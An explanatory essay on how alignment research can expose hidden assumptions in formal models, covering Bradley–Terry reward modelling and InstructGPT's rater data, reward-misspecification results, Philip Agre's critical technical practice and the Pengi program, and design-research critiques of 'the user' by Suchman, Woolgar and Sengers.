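# How AI alignment research can uncover the hidden assumptions in its formal models

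## What a formal model of alignment takes for granted

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems behave in line with human intentions and values, according to the survey *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023). Nobody can write down in full what people want from such a system, so developers train it on a measurable stand-in. The system can score very well on the stand-in while people who look at its behaviour judge it a failure.

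Much of the technical work in alignment relies on formalisms, which are mathematical or computational models in which researchers state a problem so that they can prove something about it or write a program to solve it. Every formalism leaves things out, and its users know about many of the omissions. A hidden assumption is a premise that a result or method needs but that its users do not state or no longer notice. Users have trouble finding these premises because people who work in a notation every day tend to think in it.

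### The standard parts

Most alignment formalisms are based on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. They divide the world into an agent and its environment. At each step the agent receives an observation and responds with an action. In the textbook version, the environment also returns a reward, which is a single number, and training pushes the agent towards behaviour that collects a large total. A rule called the reward function sets this number for each situation and action. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) points out that standard reinforcement learning treats this rule as a fixed part of the environment, which the agent's designer cannot change.

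The utility function comes from economics and decision theory. It assigns a number to each outcome, and the theorist models an agent as choosing the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that any agent whose choices obey certain axioms can be modelled this way. Researchers usually assign rewards to steps and utilities to outcomes, but in alignment they use both to put what somebody wants into a form that a machine can maximise.

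The person on whose behalf an AI system acts is called the user or, in a term from economics, the principal. A system is usually considered aligned with its principal if it acts to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) use the term "preferentist" for the wider outlook that preferences adequately represent human values and that developers should align AI with those preferences.

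### Fitting a reward to human choices

It is easy to write a reward for a chess program, such as one point for a win and nothing for a loss, but hard to write one for a backflip or a helpful answer to a question. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) replaced the environment's reward with one learned from a person's judgments. The person watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and indicated which was better. A neural network learned to predict those choices, and its output served as the reward. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

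The link between choices and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(x) for the reward of option x. The probability that a person chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y))))

Equal rewards give x an even chance. A lead of one point gives x a 73 per cent chance, a lead of two points gives it 88 per cent, and the curve flattens towards certainty as the lead grows. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every reward leaves the chances unchanged. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to a 1928 paper by Zermelo on chess. Bradley and Terry rediscovered the formula independently in 1952, and the Elo ratings of chess players use a closely related one.

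To fit a reward function to a record of choices, the researcher adjusts the function's parameters until the formula makes the record as a whole as probable as possible. In practice a computer minimises the average of −log P over all the recorded pairs. With language models, x and y are two answers to the same prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. The researchers split each ranking into pairs, fitted a reward function to the pairs, and then trained the language model to write answers that scored highly. A network that scores new outputs in this way is called a preference model, or reward model. Lambert reports that most preference tuning of language models uses the Bradley–Terry form.

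### How assumptions hide in the formula

The reward function r has no subscript for the person choosing, so one function has to account for the choices of every rater in the dataset. The formula does not state the assumption that the raters agree. The usual data format also leaves out the rater. A recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), warns that two reasonable annotators may disagree, yet the standard record it describes holds only a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response, with no field for the annotator. The roughly 40 InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. To save money, the researchers had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each, which makes it hard to see afterwards where the contractors would have disagreed. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* discusses all this frankly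 in its closing pages, but the equation does not include any of it.

Statisticians who used the model on food knew to check whether judges disagreed. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, retells an example from 1952 in which two judges tasted roast pork from hogs on three different diets, comparing each pair of diets five times. One judge chose the first diet in one of ten comparisons, and the other chose it in seven. When the judges' results are combined, the diets win 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons, which looks like indifference. The test for a difference between diets gives 1.07, and chance alone would produce a value above about 6 one time in twenty. The test for disagreement between the judges gives 8.50. Bradley lets each group of judges have its own ratings and tests the hypothesis that the ratings are the same across groups. The formula that language-model developers use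 builds that hypothesis into its notation as an assumption.

Researchers did state how they treated error. One way to derive the Bradley–Terry formula is to suppose that each option makes an impression on the chooser equal to its true worth plus some random noise, and that the chooser picks whichever impression is stronger. Mistakes then come only from the noise, and they become vanishingly rare as the gap in worth between the options widens. Christiano and colleagues thought that human raters make mistakes at a steady rate even when the answer is obvious, so they added a 10 per cent chance that the rater answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95 per cent. The InstructGPT loss, printed five years later, has no such term, and neither does the derivation in Lambert's textbook. Perhaps the term made no practical difference for language models, but someone who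 learns the model from these later sources won't see the caveat that raters also make mistakes on obvious choices.

Both versions also make a larger idealisation by assuming that errors have no consistent direction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If a labeller does this consistently, the error is systematic rather than random. The fitting procedure cannot distinguish this habit from a genuine preference for confident answers, so it raises the reward for confidence.

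The assumption that is hardest to see is in the word "preference", which implies that a person has a ranking to report. In the 2017 experiments, a rater could choose a clip, call the two equal, or say that they were impossible to compare. Christiano and colleagues left the "impossible to compare" answers out of the database. This is sensible if an incomparable pair is a failed measurement, but less sensible if people sometimes have no ranking to report. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this happens, because some human values resist measurement on a common scale and because people construct preferences from more basic reasons and values. The InstructGPT labels raise a related doubt. The researchers asked labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same person could properly rank the same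 two answers differently under the two instructions, so the recorded preference looks more like a judgement against a set of criteria. Lambert notes that some behavioural economists go further and doubt that preferences exist at all, except as a tool for capturing habits, norms and duties indirectly.

A researcher who knows which rater made each choice can test whether the raters share a reward. With an independent standard for a good answer, the researcher can also check whether their errors lean in one direction. No comparable test exists for the model's vocabulary, because anything a rater does is either recorded as a preference or not recorded at all.

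### Reflexive critique and ordinary criticism

Alignment researchers often criticise one another's models. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, examine the standard model of people as "noisily rational", meaning that they choose better actions with higher probability. (The Bradley–Terry formula applies this model to two options.) They list well-documented human biases that the model ignores and ask how much damage the mismatch does. Such a mismatch between a model's assumptions and the people or world it describes is called misspecification. Hong and colleagues still assume that a person has a true reward function, that behaviour is evidence of it, and that the task is to estimate it. Their proofs assume that the data pick out a single true reward, which they call a rather strong assumption and set aside as a separate matter.

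In reflexive critique, researchers examine their own field's concepts, methods and social position. Philip Agre's "critical technical practice" is one worked-out version. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues examine a concept when they ask whether a reward function is the right thing to estimate. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* briefly addresses social position. The researchers write that they are aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", because they wrote the labelling instructions and settled the contractors' hard cases in a shared chat room. They add that the waitlist from which OpenAI drew its early customers began with the company's own employees, and those customers' prompts shaped the training data.

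The two activities differ mostly in what the critic is prepared to give up, and the line between them is not sharp. A theorem proved within a framework can be a reason to abandon that framework. Hong and colleagues say that if small errors in the human model could make the inferred reward badly wrong, the whole framework of learning rewards from people would seem ill-fated.

### The defence of simplification

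Formalists usually reply that it is uninformative to say people are more complicated than a formula, because every model simplifies and one that left nothing out would be useless. They consider a simplification harmless until someone shows otherwise.

Good evidence supports the reply. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the noise in human judgement follows a logistic curve. The older Thurstone–Mosteller model assumes a normal curve, and nobody has a strong reason to think that human sensation follows either. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two fitted models are usually very similar, and Bradley cites a trial on typewriter carbon papers with the same result. The noise may well not be logistic, but assuming that it is would not have mattered. Bradley also found, over long experience with food and consumer testing, that the Bradley–Terry model usually fits.

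But he also places some of the burden of proof on statisticians. He writes that they must always check the validity of their models where they can, and he supplies a test for it. When the model failed, it was often because one product had a characteristic the others lacked and tasters responded to it, which a single scale of worth cannot represent.

Bradley's test addresses one kind of harm, poor prediction of people's choices. That is too weak a test for alignment, because the fitted reward is then used to steer a system, and a model can describe behaviour almost perfectly while getting the reward badly wrong. Hong and colleagues prove this for tasks with continuous actions. However small a departure from the assumed model one allows, some pattern of human behaviour within that limit makes the squared error in the inferred reward more than half the largest possible. They regard the construction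 as contrived, since the imaginary person has to deviate at exactly the actions that happen to be in the dataset. Their more encouraging second theorem adds the condition that, roughly, an action that becomes less likely as some reward rises never becomes more likely as it rises further. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most a constant times the average error in the human model, so better models of people give a better guarantee. Their experiments, with simulated biases and with data from real people, agreed with the second theorem, though they also give a simple navigation task that violates its condition.

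*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) is more pessimistic. It works out exactly which departures from an assumed model keep the error in the inferred reward below a given threshold, and concludes that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. Both sets of theorems can be true. Mathematics alone cannot determine which set describes a given application, because that depends on how the people in it actually deviate from the assumed model.

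Particular cases are therefore more persuasive than general bounds. *Human irrationality* (2021) considers a short-sighted person in a grid world who sees only a few steps ahead and heads for a modest reward nearby because a better one is out of view. A learner that treats all mistakes as random concludes that the nearby reward must be about as good as the distant one. Across the simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did far more damage than the irrationality itself. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper picks a pack of peanuts while a robot has the wrong idea of what else was available. In the most extreme case, the robot takes the choice as evidence for the opposite of what the shopper wants. The same study finds that some wrong assumptions do much less harm than others, which supports the formalists' case. Both studies provide the right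 kind of demonstration because they identify a specific way in which people might depart from the model and show that it changes the conclusion about what they want. But they use small artificial settings, and the grid world concerns inference from actions, so the effect may not be the same size when raters compare two paragraphs of text.

All four of these studies measure harm by comparing an inferred reward with a true one. That works for the shared reward and for random errors, where a critic can say what the truth would look like and how far the model misses it, but not for the complaint about the word "preference". If people have no complete ranking for a reward function to capture, there is no true reward to compare with the estimate, and asking the critic to show an error in the estimate assumes that a true reward exists. The critic would need other evidence, for instance that people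 reject on reflection what a system does after training on their recorded preferences, or that a system built on a different representation serves them better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose several alternative representations, including utilities with more than one dimension, which allow one option to be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another.

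## Philip Agre's critical technical practice

In the 1980s, as a doctoral student at the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Philip Agre ran into a difficulty with the word "planning" much like the one that "preference" poses for reward models. He thought that AI had got stuck, and he took years to work out why. He wrote *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* (1997), which is partly a memoir and partly a method, after leaving computing for the social sciences.

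Critical technical practice is technical work that also examines the metaphors and assumptions of its own field. Its practitioners keep building systems, and they treat the ways those systems fail as evidence about the ideas behind them. Most of Agre's essay is about why technical people have trouble seeing their own assumptions, though he also hopes for more ethical discussion. Blackwell (2025), in *Two cultures of interdisciplinarity*, observes that people anxious about the ethics of AI often take the phrase "critical technical practice" as an appeal about how engineers should behave. Masis (2025), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, stays closer to Agre's focus on assumptions, presenting Agre's AI as a kind of mathematised philosophy whose metaphors come from its history.

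### The two meanings of "planning"

An AI planner of that period started from a goal and a description of the world, worked out a series of actions that would achieve the goal, and then executed them. Agre points out that "planning" has both an everyday meaning and a formal one. The everyday meaning makes the program interesting, since a made-up word would not give its author the same sense of achievement. The formal meaning defines planning in terms of data structures and procedures, which makes it possible to write the program.

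Agre traces the ambiguity of "plan" to *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, a 1960 book by the psychologists Miller, Galanter and Pribram. They defined a Plan as any hierarchical process in an organism that can control the order of a sequence of operations, but never defined "process". When they used the word, they meant something narrower, such as a simple feedback loop or a branching tree of steps. Nearly all later AI researchers took a plan to be a symbolic structure that works like a computer program.

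If someone denies that people run program-like structures in their heads, a colleague used to the broad definition of planning will hear a denial that any coherent process organises human behaviour. According to Agre, the idea that people do not live by planning was "just short of unintelligible" in AI, and at best it sounded like behaviourism, the school of psychology that the field's founders had rebelled against. Much of the field's productivity, he says, came from loose vocabulary, which let researchers carry a technique from storytelling to medical diagnosis to shopping trips. It also let them make wildly unreasonable assumptions without knowing it.

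In his doctoral dissertation, *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, Agre (1988) wrote "Plan" for the program-like structure and "plan" for what people ordinarily make. People certainly use plans, he wrote, but a plan is only one of the things they draw on in deciding what to do. Some of his colleagues could talk perceptively at home about their creative use of recipes but insisted at work that plans are like computer programs. A reader of alignment papers could easily separate "Preference" from "preference" in the same way. This would show where an author moves from one meaning to the other, though it would not supply a better concept.

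### Notes, names and reading

Agre struggled to find better concepts. As a new graduate student, he tried to do original work on how machines learn concepts, but he kept arriving at the idea that all possible definitions of a concept form a mathematical lattice and that the learner reasons by moving around in it. Others had already worked this idea out in full. Fifteen years later, he thought the idea was inescapable only for someone who shared the field's assumptions about concepts, evidence and learning.

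So he began to look outside the literature for real-life examples of planning. For a couple of years, after washing the dishes or taking out the rubbish, he would write down an episode in as much detail as he could remember. He also invented names for any aspects that seemed to matter to a technical problem. The names worked best at a middle level of abstraction, so he and a fellow student, David Chapman, called the method "intermediation". One of the names was "hassle", for a small problem that recurs in a routine, such as cutlery sliding towards the waste disposal unit during the washing-up. After Agre wrote out both the episode and the general pattern, he noticed similar hassles in other activities without trying to.

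Someone who looks for hassles will find them, and Agre agrees that he did. But he says that writing out an episode in full raised endless further questions, many of them not about hassles. Examples in his dissertation make this believable. People put the bowls they have used back on top of the stack, so the bowls they never use sink to the bottom, and the stack ends up sorted although nobody meant to sort it. Agre also describes leaving his coat on a filing cabinet outside his office, where it stopped the door from closing. The next day it happened again, but he knew at once what was wrong. On the third day he moved the coat as he turned to go in, and on the fourth he put it down well away from the door. Each day he applied the lesson a little earlier in the routine. A researcher looking for Plans would probably have missed both patterns.

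Agre selected these stories from his recollections of his own habits, and he did not present them as strong evidence. He wrote that no list of stories could compel anyone to adopt one technical proposal over another, and that his were meant to improve the intuitions people bring to technical work. Intermediation can produce hypotheses, but they then need to be tested in some other way.

Agre also looked for people who claimed to know what was wrong with AI, among them the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman. They led him to Martin Heidegger's *Being and Time* and Harold Garfinkel's *Studies in Ethnomethodology*. At first he couldn't understand either book because he tried to read each as the specification of a mechanism. He got further once he read them as descriptions of what ordinary activity is like. He took a more widely applicable technique from Michel Foucault.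 When two schools of thought disagree, the reader puts off deciding which is right and asks whether both belong to one intellectual formation, and how that formation arose. Agre tried this on behaviourism and the cognitive psychology that replaced it.

All this took Agre a lot of time. A foundation that existed to support military research paid for his first five years as a graduate student, and MIT let students it considered smart freely pursue odd projects. He spent many months on phenomenology and literary theory while drawing a student salary. A researcher with a conference deadline could more easily keep a notebook like his than do that much reading.

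### RA and Pengi

An AI dissertation had to rest on a working program, so Agre needed one that behaved sensibly without Plans. His first program, RA, worked in a "blocks world", a simulated table of toy blocks that was a standard AI test. A conventional planner would choose the whole sequence of moves before executing it. RA instead reasoned about its situation afresh at every moment, weighing the arguments for and against each option, which Agre called a "running argument". Agre thought that life is almost wholly routine, so the reasons for acting change little from one moment to the next. To save computation, RA recorded the reasons behind each new piece of reasoning and could reuse the work when the same reasons came up again.

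Chapman wrote the second program, Pengi, with some help from Agre towards the end. In *Pengi*, Agre and Chapman (1987) wanted to show that very simple machinery could produce complex behaviour that looks planned, without an explicit model of the world. Pengi played the arcade game Pengo, in which bees chase a penguin through a maze of ice blocks. A bee can kill the penguin by reaching it or kicking a block into it, and the penguin can kill a bee by kicking a block into it.

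Chapman explained the mechanism in Marick's *An interview with David Chapman about the offloaded brain*. A simulated visual system put markers on a few objects that mattered at the time, such as the bee that was currently a threat, and moved the markers as the objects moved. At each tick of the game's clock, it sent a set of yes-or-no values to a central system, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates with no memory. The network's output was a direction to move in and whether to kick. For example, when the penguin, a block and a bee were in a line, the network moved the penguin out of the way if the bee was nearer to the block. If the penguin was nearer, the network sent it to kick the block at the bee.

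Some of Pengi's manoeuvres would have looked planned to a spectator, such as kicking a block so that it stopped in line with a bee, following it, and kicking it again. The program had only a response to the first arrangement of objects and another to the last. If the bee wandered off halfway, the last arrangement never appeared and Pengi responded to whatever was there.

Pengi also had no permanent names for things. A conventional program might store facts about bee 12, but Pengi's markers stood for roles, such as "the bee that is chasing me", and the same bee could fill different roles at different times. Agre called this "deictic representation", after the linguists' term for words like "this" and "now", whose reference depends on the situation. He thought that tracking the objective identity of things was seldom useful to an agent and usually got in its way.

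Some years later, Agre saw that both programs had kept an assumption he had been trying to escape. He describes each simulated agent as looking at its world from a bird's-eye view, as if it were infinitely far away from everything except the one instrument it could move, which was a cartoon hand in RA and the penguin in Pengi. AI papers drew their diagrams from this angle, which made it seem reasonable for an agent to see all its surroundings. In RA, the blocks had their names written on them, so the program never had to work out which object a symbol stood for. Pengi had no labels to read, but because it also had no body or particular location, everything on the screen might matter at any moment. It could keep referring to the same object only by following it across the screen, which served much the same purpose as the names in RA.

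Two of Agre's critics, Vera and Simon (1993), had already noticed part of this. *Situated Action* defended the established view, which Herbert Simon had helped to create, that intelligence depends on manipulating symbols. Vera and Simon remarked that every object in Pengi's world was visible to it, and concluded that the task was not really complex. They were assessing the task's difficulty, but they found the same feature of the test environment that Agre found when he looked for assumptions. That feature does not appear in Pengi's circuit or in the theory of deictic representation, so an audit of either would have missed it.

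### Why alternatives are hard to create

Agre gives four reasons why researchers have trouble getting away from a field's standard methods.

- They find it hard to become aware of all the assumptions under their practices, which include metaphors and ways of writing papers as well as technical methods.
- Once they have a different intuition, they find it hard to turn it into a new kind of program or a new way of building one.
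- Once they have a new method, other people can describe it in the old vocabulary and call it nothing new.
- A new method can seldom handle a real case by itself. Its inventors have to combine it with established methods, and these may distort it back towards the old approach.

The bird's-eye view is one assumption that its users could not see. Pengi may also show the distorting effect of established methods, since it had a fairly realistic model of vision but chose actions using a mechanism based on RA's.

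The "nothing new" complaint is the best documented. In 1989 the AI researcher Matthew Ginsberg criticised "universal plans", which specify in advance what to do in every possible situation, and he counted Pengi as an approximate example. Chapman replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989) that Pengi used no plans of any kind. In 1993 Vera and Simon argued that Pengi used ordinary symbols. They counted a pattern as a symbol if it can designate something, so "the bee that is chasing me" qualified because it designates whichever bee is doing the chasing. They saw no need for a new theoretical paradigm to play a video game. One of them had helped to write a program in Soar, a standard symbolic architecture, that played Super Mario Bros. and also picked out objects by their roles, such as "closest enemy".

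This may be an example of the elastic vocabulary, or Vera and Simon may simply be right. Their definition is broad enough to include Rodney Brooks's mobile robots, which avoided obstacles by adding up sonar readings and which Brooks had presented as a break with symbolic AI. But they did state a definition, and they had a good argument for its breadth. If a representation whose reference depends on the situation is not a symbol, then the words "this" and "she" are not symbols either. Agre (1993) answered them in *The Symbolic Worldview*, published in the same issue of the journal. By 1997 he conceded that people who call an innovation nothing radically new will be right in some ways and wrong in others, and that it takes tremendous effort to determine which. The Mario program suggests one way to divide the question. Pengi's technique worked inside the old framework, so the technique alone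 did not require anyone to abandon that framework.

### The test by impasse

Agre at first hoped to replace AI's foundations. He later gave up on revolutions and proposed that researchers use technical difficulties to diagnose problems in their ideas. A recurring difficulty, or impasse, may be a symptom of a mistaken assumption.

The test starts from a technical proposal that seems to rest on a mistake about people. Agre tells the critic to work out what trouble the mistake should cause in practice, and then to look for that trouble in the technical work. If it is there, the critic should reinterpret the difficulty and carry on with a revised idea, which will run into difficulties of its own, rather than announce that the whole approach has failed. If the trouble is not there, Agre suggests checking whether it is hidden by vague language, notation, the design of experiments or assumptions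 that seem unproblematic.

An early version of this approach appears in Agre's dissertation. He used "mentalism" for the habit of describing the mind as an inner space cut off from an outer world, and he asked what problems mentalist research should run into if interaction with the world were the better starting point. He expected researchers to reconnect the inside and outside covertly, and he thought they had done so by tacitly pretending that the world was inside the head. This prediction is a weak test because almost any theory of perception would satisfy it.

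The amount of computation that planning requires looks like a clearer example. If people do not get through the day by working everything out in advance, a machine that tries to might be hopelessly slow. According to Nautilus' *The Limits of Formal Learning, or Why Robots Can't Dance* (2016), Chapman was the first to apply the mathematics of computational complexity to robot planning, and he proved a similar result, that no feasible general method could plan for all contingencies.

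But it is not obvious what Chapman's proof implies about planning. Ginsberg had used a similar argument against universal plans, whose expected size grows exponentially with the number of sensors. Chapman answered that the same reasoning would make vision impossible, because it applies to arbitrary functions, while real tasks have structure that a program can exploit. A defender of planning could say the same about Chapman's result. Agre had already warned in his dissertation that complexity theory was the wrong tool for judging theories of activity. Vera and Simon thought that critics had an outdated picture of plans, and pointed to systems that adjusted flexible plans in real time. The impasse was real, but people who agreed on the mathematics still disagreed about which assumption to blame. Agre says that some difficulties are superficial and others are symptoms of deep confusion, but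 he gives no rule for telling them apart.

A worse problem arises when the predicted trouble does not appear. If the critic can always say that something is masking it, the prediction can never fail. Agre does not say when a critic should accept that an assumption was harmless. The critic can partly fix this by naming the feature that supposedly masks the trouble and then removing that feature, for instance by taking the labels off the blocks or restricting the program's input.

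Something like this happened by accident in robotics. Vera and Simon report that Chuck Thorpe and his colleagues had built robots that found their own way around buildings and classrooms. When the group began work on an outdoor vehicle in 1984, the indoor robots failed badly in natural surroundings, and the researchers had to rethink every aspect of the task. The indoor setting had hidden the impasse. These robots were functionally similar to Brooks's, so a setting could also hide an impasse from researchers who put interaction first.

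### The demand for a better system

When Agre explained his intuitions to colleagues, they told him to write programs that solved problems better than anyone else's, and said everybody would then believe him. In 1988 he nearly agreed. He wrote in his dissertation that the final test of an engineering proposal is whether it works, and that his view suggested machinery that did. By 1997 he thought the demand was wrong and gave several answers to it.

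A field seems to need some room to reflect on its methods. If every paper had to end with a new working system, many valuable criticisms would probably never appear. Alignment research already accepts part of this, since Skalse and Abate could publish theorems about misspecification without offering a better way to learn rewards.

Another of Agre's answers is that the field had a double standard. AI researchers made claims about knowledge and learning, as scientists do, but when critics said they had misunderstood knowledge or learning, the researchers replied as engineers that only performance counts. Some said their systems had knowledge as such, rather than human knowledge, and then compared the systems with people. Agre is persuasive here too, because someone who claims to have modelled what people know or want has made a claim about people, and a high score on a task does not establish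 it.

Agre's remaining answer is harder to accept. He says that if a critic's program works, someone will describe it as having knowledge and executing plans, so critics who are asked for a working alternative have to state their disagreement in the language they dispute. This is a fair description of what happened to Pengi, but as a general defence it would excuse any alternative from any test.

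A dispute over building blocks shows that a narrow version of the demand can be reasonable. Ginsberg had suggested that methods like Pengi's could not be used to stack lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", because there are so many possible arrangements. In a day, Chapman wrote Blockhead, a program that used a few visual markers and a circuit of 152 gates. He demonstrated it on a problem with 45 blocks, and it acted correctly in all of the roughly 10^56 possible arrangements. Either side could check whether the blocks spelled the word without first agreeing on what a plan is. The program showed that the task could be done, but how to describe the program remained open to dispute. Vera and Simon later argued that Blockhead's markers were internal representations like any others.

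Chapman told Marick that Pengi followed moving objects better than people can but played much worse than a reasonably competent human, because he and Agre had programmed only a small number of responses. They meant to add more but abandoned the program because Agre was under pressure to finish his doctorate and Chapman wanted to take the research in a different direction. In 1989 Chapman thought the best criticisms of Pengi were that it worked in only one domain, did not improve with practice and could not deal with some new situations. He attributed these limits to the program rather than the research behind it. He had an interest in defending the research, and nobody built the fuller version that might have proved him right.

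### The reception of interactionist AI

By 1997 other researchers had cited the Pengi paper extensively, and Agre described interactionist research as reasonably well established as one approach within AI. He was unsure how much credit to take. Citing the historian Paul Edwards, he says the paper was popular partly because its ideas happened to suit a shift in American military strategy towards autonomous battlefield robots. The military research agency ARPA and the AI community soon agreed on the need for "autonomous agents" and "reactive planning", with little involvement from Agre or Chapman. Agre wonders whether changes in military thinking had subliminally influenced his own work, or had made his laboratory more willing to tolerate it. He says he cannot know, and he leaves it to others to judge whether his attempts at reform had any effect.

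The label "reactive planning" suggests that the field took up the programs more readily than the critique. Chapman complained in 1989 that people wrongly called Pengi reactive, and he denied that it planned. Some of the ideas from the notebooks got into formal work. *Lifeworld Analysis* (Agre and Horswill, 1997) provides formal tools for describing the conventions and invariants that agents maintain in their surroundings, and how these reduce the computation an agent needs. An everyday example would be a stack of bowls that sorts itself.

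Chapman gave his own assessment of the movement in 2017 on his website, Meaningness. He recalls rapid progress in the mid-1980s, when researchers in seemingly unrelated fields found that they were working on the same issues, but says the movement fizzled out five years later. He blames historical accidents, mainly the personal circumstances of those involved, rather than intellectual flaws. Once they stopped pushing, he says, cognitive science mostly went back to its old ideas, and later researchers rediscovered many of the newer ones without knowing about the earlier work. Chapman is not a neutral judge, and part of his own account is hard to reconcile with this explanation. He reports that Dreyfus, whose work had enormously influenced him and Agre, wrote to say that practically everything in one of their 1986 papers was wrong, and that he eventually came to agree entirely.

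It is also unclear how much the philosophy contributed. Brooks and others were working on similar problems at the same time, with what Agre calls a less elaborate philosophical approach. The 1986 paper, which Chapman reproduces on Meaningness, says that most researchers who came to share the new view did so reluctantly, and only when forced to by a problem such as programming a mobile robot or getting around the computational cost of planning. This is decent evidence for Agre's idea that an impasse can expose a mistaken assumption, but weaker evidence that researchers need to keep notebooks or read Heidegger first. Agre would reply that the reading helps them understand what an impasse means.

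Agre thought that critical technical practice would need new forms of language, along with career strategies and social networks to support it. These did not develop around him. He left computing, Chapman dropped the research programme, and the dissidents people grouped them with never tried to form a school.

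## How design research and sociology question the idea of the user

Agre's ideas lasted longer in human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use computers and designs systems for them. HCI researchers have a practical reason to examine the idea of "the user", because designers have to imagine the people who will use a machine before most of them have used it, and they build what they imagine into its buttons and instructions. Sociologists of technology study how companies form these ideas of their customers. Alignment formalisms also contain an imagined user, the person whose choices supply the reward, so methods for examining the designer's user may work there too.

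### Suchman's photocopier study

In the early 1980s, Xerox's field staff reported that customers found one of its photocopiers "too complicated". This puzzled the designers, because even a complex photocopier is a fairly simple machine. Lucy Suchman, a critic of AI whom Agre had sought out, was working at the company's research centre in Palo Alto. She spent about 20 hours in offices watching new users. They were visibly confused, and so was Suchman, who decided she would need videotape to understand why.

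In *Plans and Situated Actions*, a 1985 Xerox report that became a book in 1987, Suchman describes how she next filmed people using the copier for the first time. They had the help of an "expert help system", a program that displayed instructions on a screen. She gave them jobs that she had seen new users struggle with, then left them alone. Some worked in pairs, so they explained to each other on tape what they thought was going on.

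The program first asked about the originals and the copies the user wanted. It used the answers to select a plan, a fixed series of steps, and displayed the instructions for one step at a time. Sensors registered some physical actions, such as opening or closing a cover, and the program also received the user's selections on the screen. To decide what to display, it started from the last step of the plan and worked backwards until it found a requirement that the machine's current state did not meet. This spared users from repeating steps they had finished. But the program had no access to what users said, looked at or misunderstood. It kept no history of their actions and could not detect whether a document was on the glass.

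Suchman transcribed the tapes in four columns. Two columns held the users' actions, one for those the machine could not detect and one for those it could. The other two held what the machine displayed and the designers' reason for displaying it. She could read across the columns to find where the users' actions diverged from the design.

One pair wanted two-sided copies of a bound journal. The copier could make these only from loose sheets, so they first made an unbound master copy. They then made their two-sided copies, found the pages in the wrong order, and started again. The screen told them to raise the document handler, an instruction for copying a bound document. They had already done that stage, so they waited for the Start button to appear. One of them thought the machine would carry on "after it realizes that we've done all that".

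Nothing happened. They asked to change the job description, decided against it, and got the same instruction again. One of them opened and closed the Bound Document Aid, hoping the machine would register that they had finished, but the display went forward a step and then back. Finally they worked out that the machine still had the job recorded as a bound document, and changed that answer to "No".

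"Two-sided copies of a bound document" still described the job as a whole but no longer the next step. The designers had assumed that what users said at the start would explain everything they did afterwards. The same assumption had worked well earlier, when the pair found that their original was larger than standard paper and restarted the same job with the reduction feature. The cover was still closed, and the program skipped straight to the Start button as if it had a record of what they had done.

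A simple memory of finished steps might have prevented this breakdown, so it is weak evidence for Suchman's larger claim that designers cannot settle in advance what an instruction will mean in every situation. Her other tapes add a little support. In one, another pair asked for five copies, got one, and wondered aloud, "What do we do then?" The sensors showed only that the machine had made a copy, so the program displayed the next step. Designers could prepare for this problem too, but only if they thought of it beforehand. Like Agre, Suchman did not deny that people make plans. In remarks quoted in Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator*, she said that people must actively apply them to their circumstances.

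Her four columns would suit the study of reward models. The rater's doubts, reasons and understanding of the task belong in the column for what the machine cannot detect. A researcher could film pairs of raters as they agree on a choice, then check how much of their discussion is missing from the training record.

### Usability trials and the definition of the user

Suchman distinguished her work from the usual "operability tests" because she was not interested in classifying users' moves as correct or erroneous. The sociologist Steve Woolgar studied such tests in "Configuring the User" (1990), an ethnography of usability trials at a computer company that also appeared in Law's collection *A Sociology of Monsters* (1991).

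In a usability trial, a company watches people try out a product and notes their difficulties. Woolgar argued that the trial also helps to define who counts as a user and what a user may do, which he called "configuring" the user. This could happen because the company has to choose people to stand in for its future customers, set them tasks, and decide which of their actions are mistakes.

Later researchers thought Woolgar had overstated designers' power. *Reconfiguring the user* draws on an ethnography of Rapid Application Development, a way of building software that involves users heavily. It argues that designers are also configured, by their own organisations and by users, and that the boundary between designers and users is fluid. Hyysalo, Pollock and Williams use Woolgar's paper to show why their field should pay more attention to its methods. They want researchers to link a series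 of studies rather than rely on a single snapshot. Trials are short, so someone who watches only a trial will not see what customers later make of the product.

Woolgar's claim applies to human feedback. The InstructGPT contractors followed OpenAI's instructions, so their "preferences" partly reflect a role they had learned. A developer could test this by giving different instructions to two similar groups of raters and measuring how far their choices diverge.

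### Reflective Design

Suchman and Woolgar analysed other people's designs. In 2005 Sengers, Boehner and colleagues, in *Reflective Design*, set out a way for designers to question their own. They adapted it from Agre's critical technical practice, which they summarise as a series of moves:

1. Identify the core metaphors of the field.
2. Notice what remains at the margin when people work within those metaphors.
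3. Invert the metaphors so that the margin moves to the centre.
4. Build a technology that embodies the alternative.

Agre recommended this kind of reflection when a field was stuck. Sengers and colleagues think every design has a centre and a margin, so designers can begin reflecting at any time. They also want users, not only designers, to reflect on the technology.

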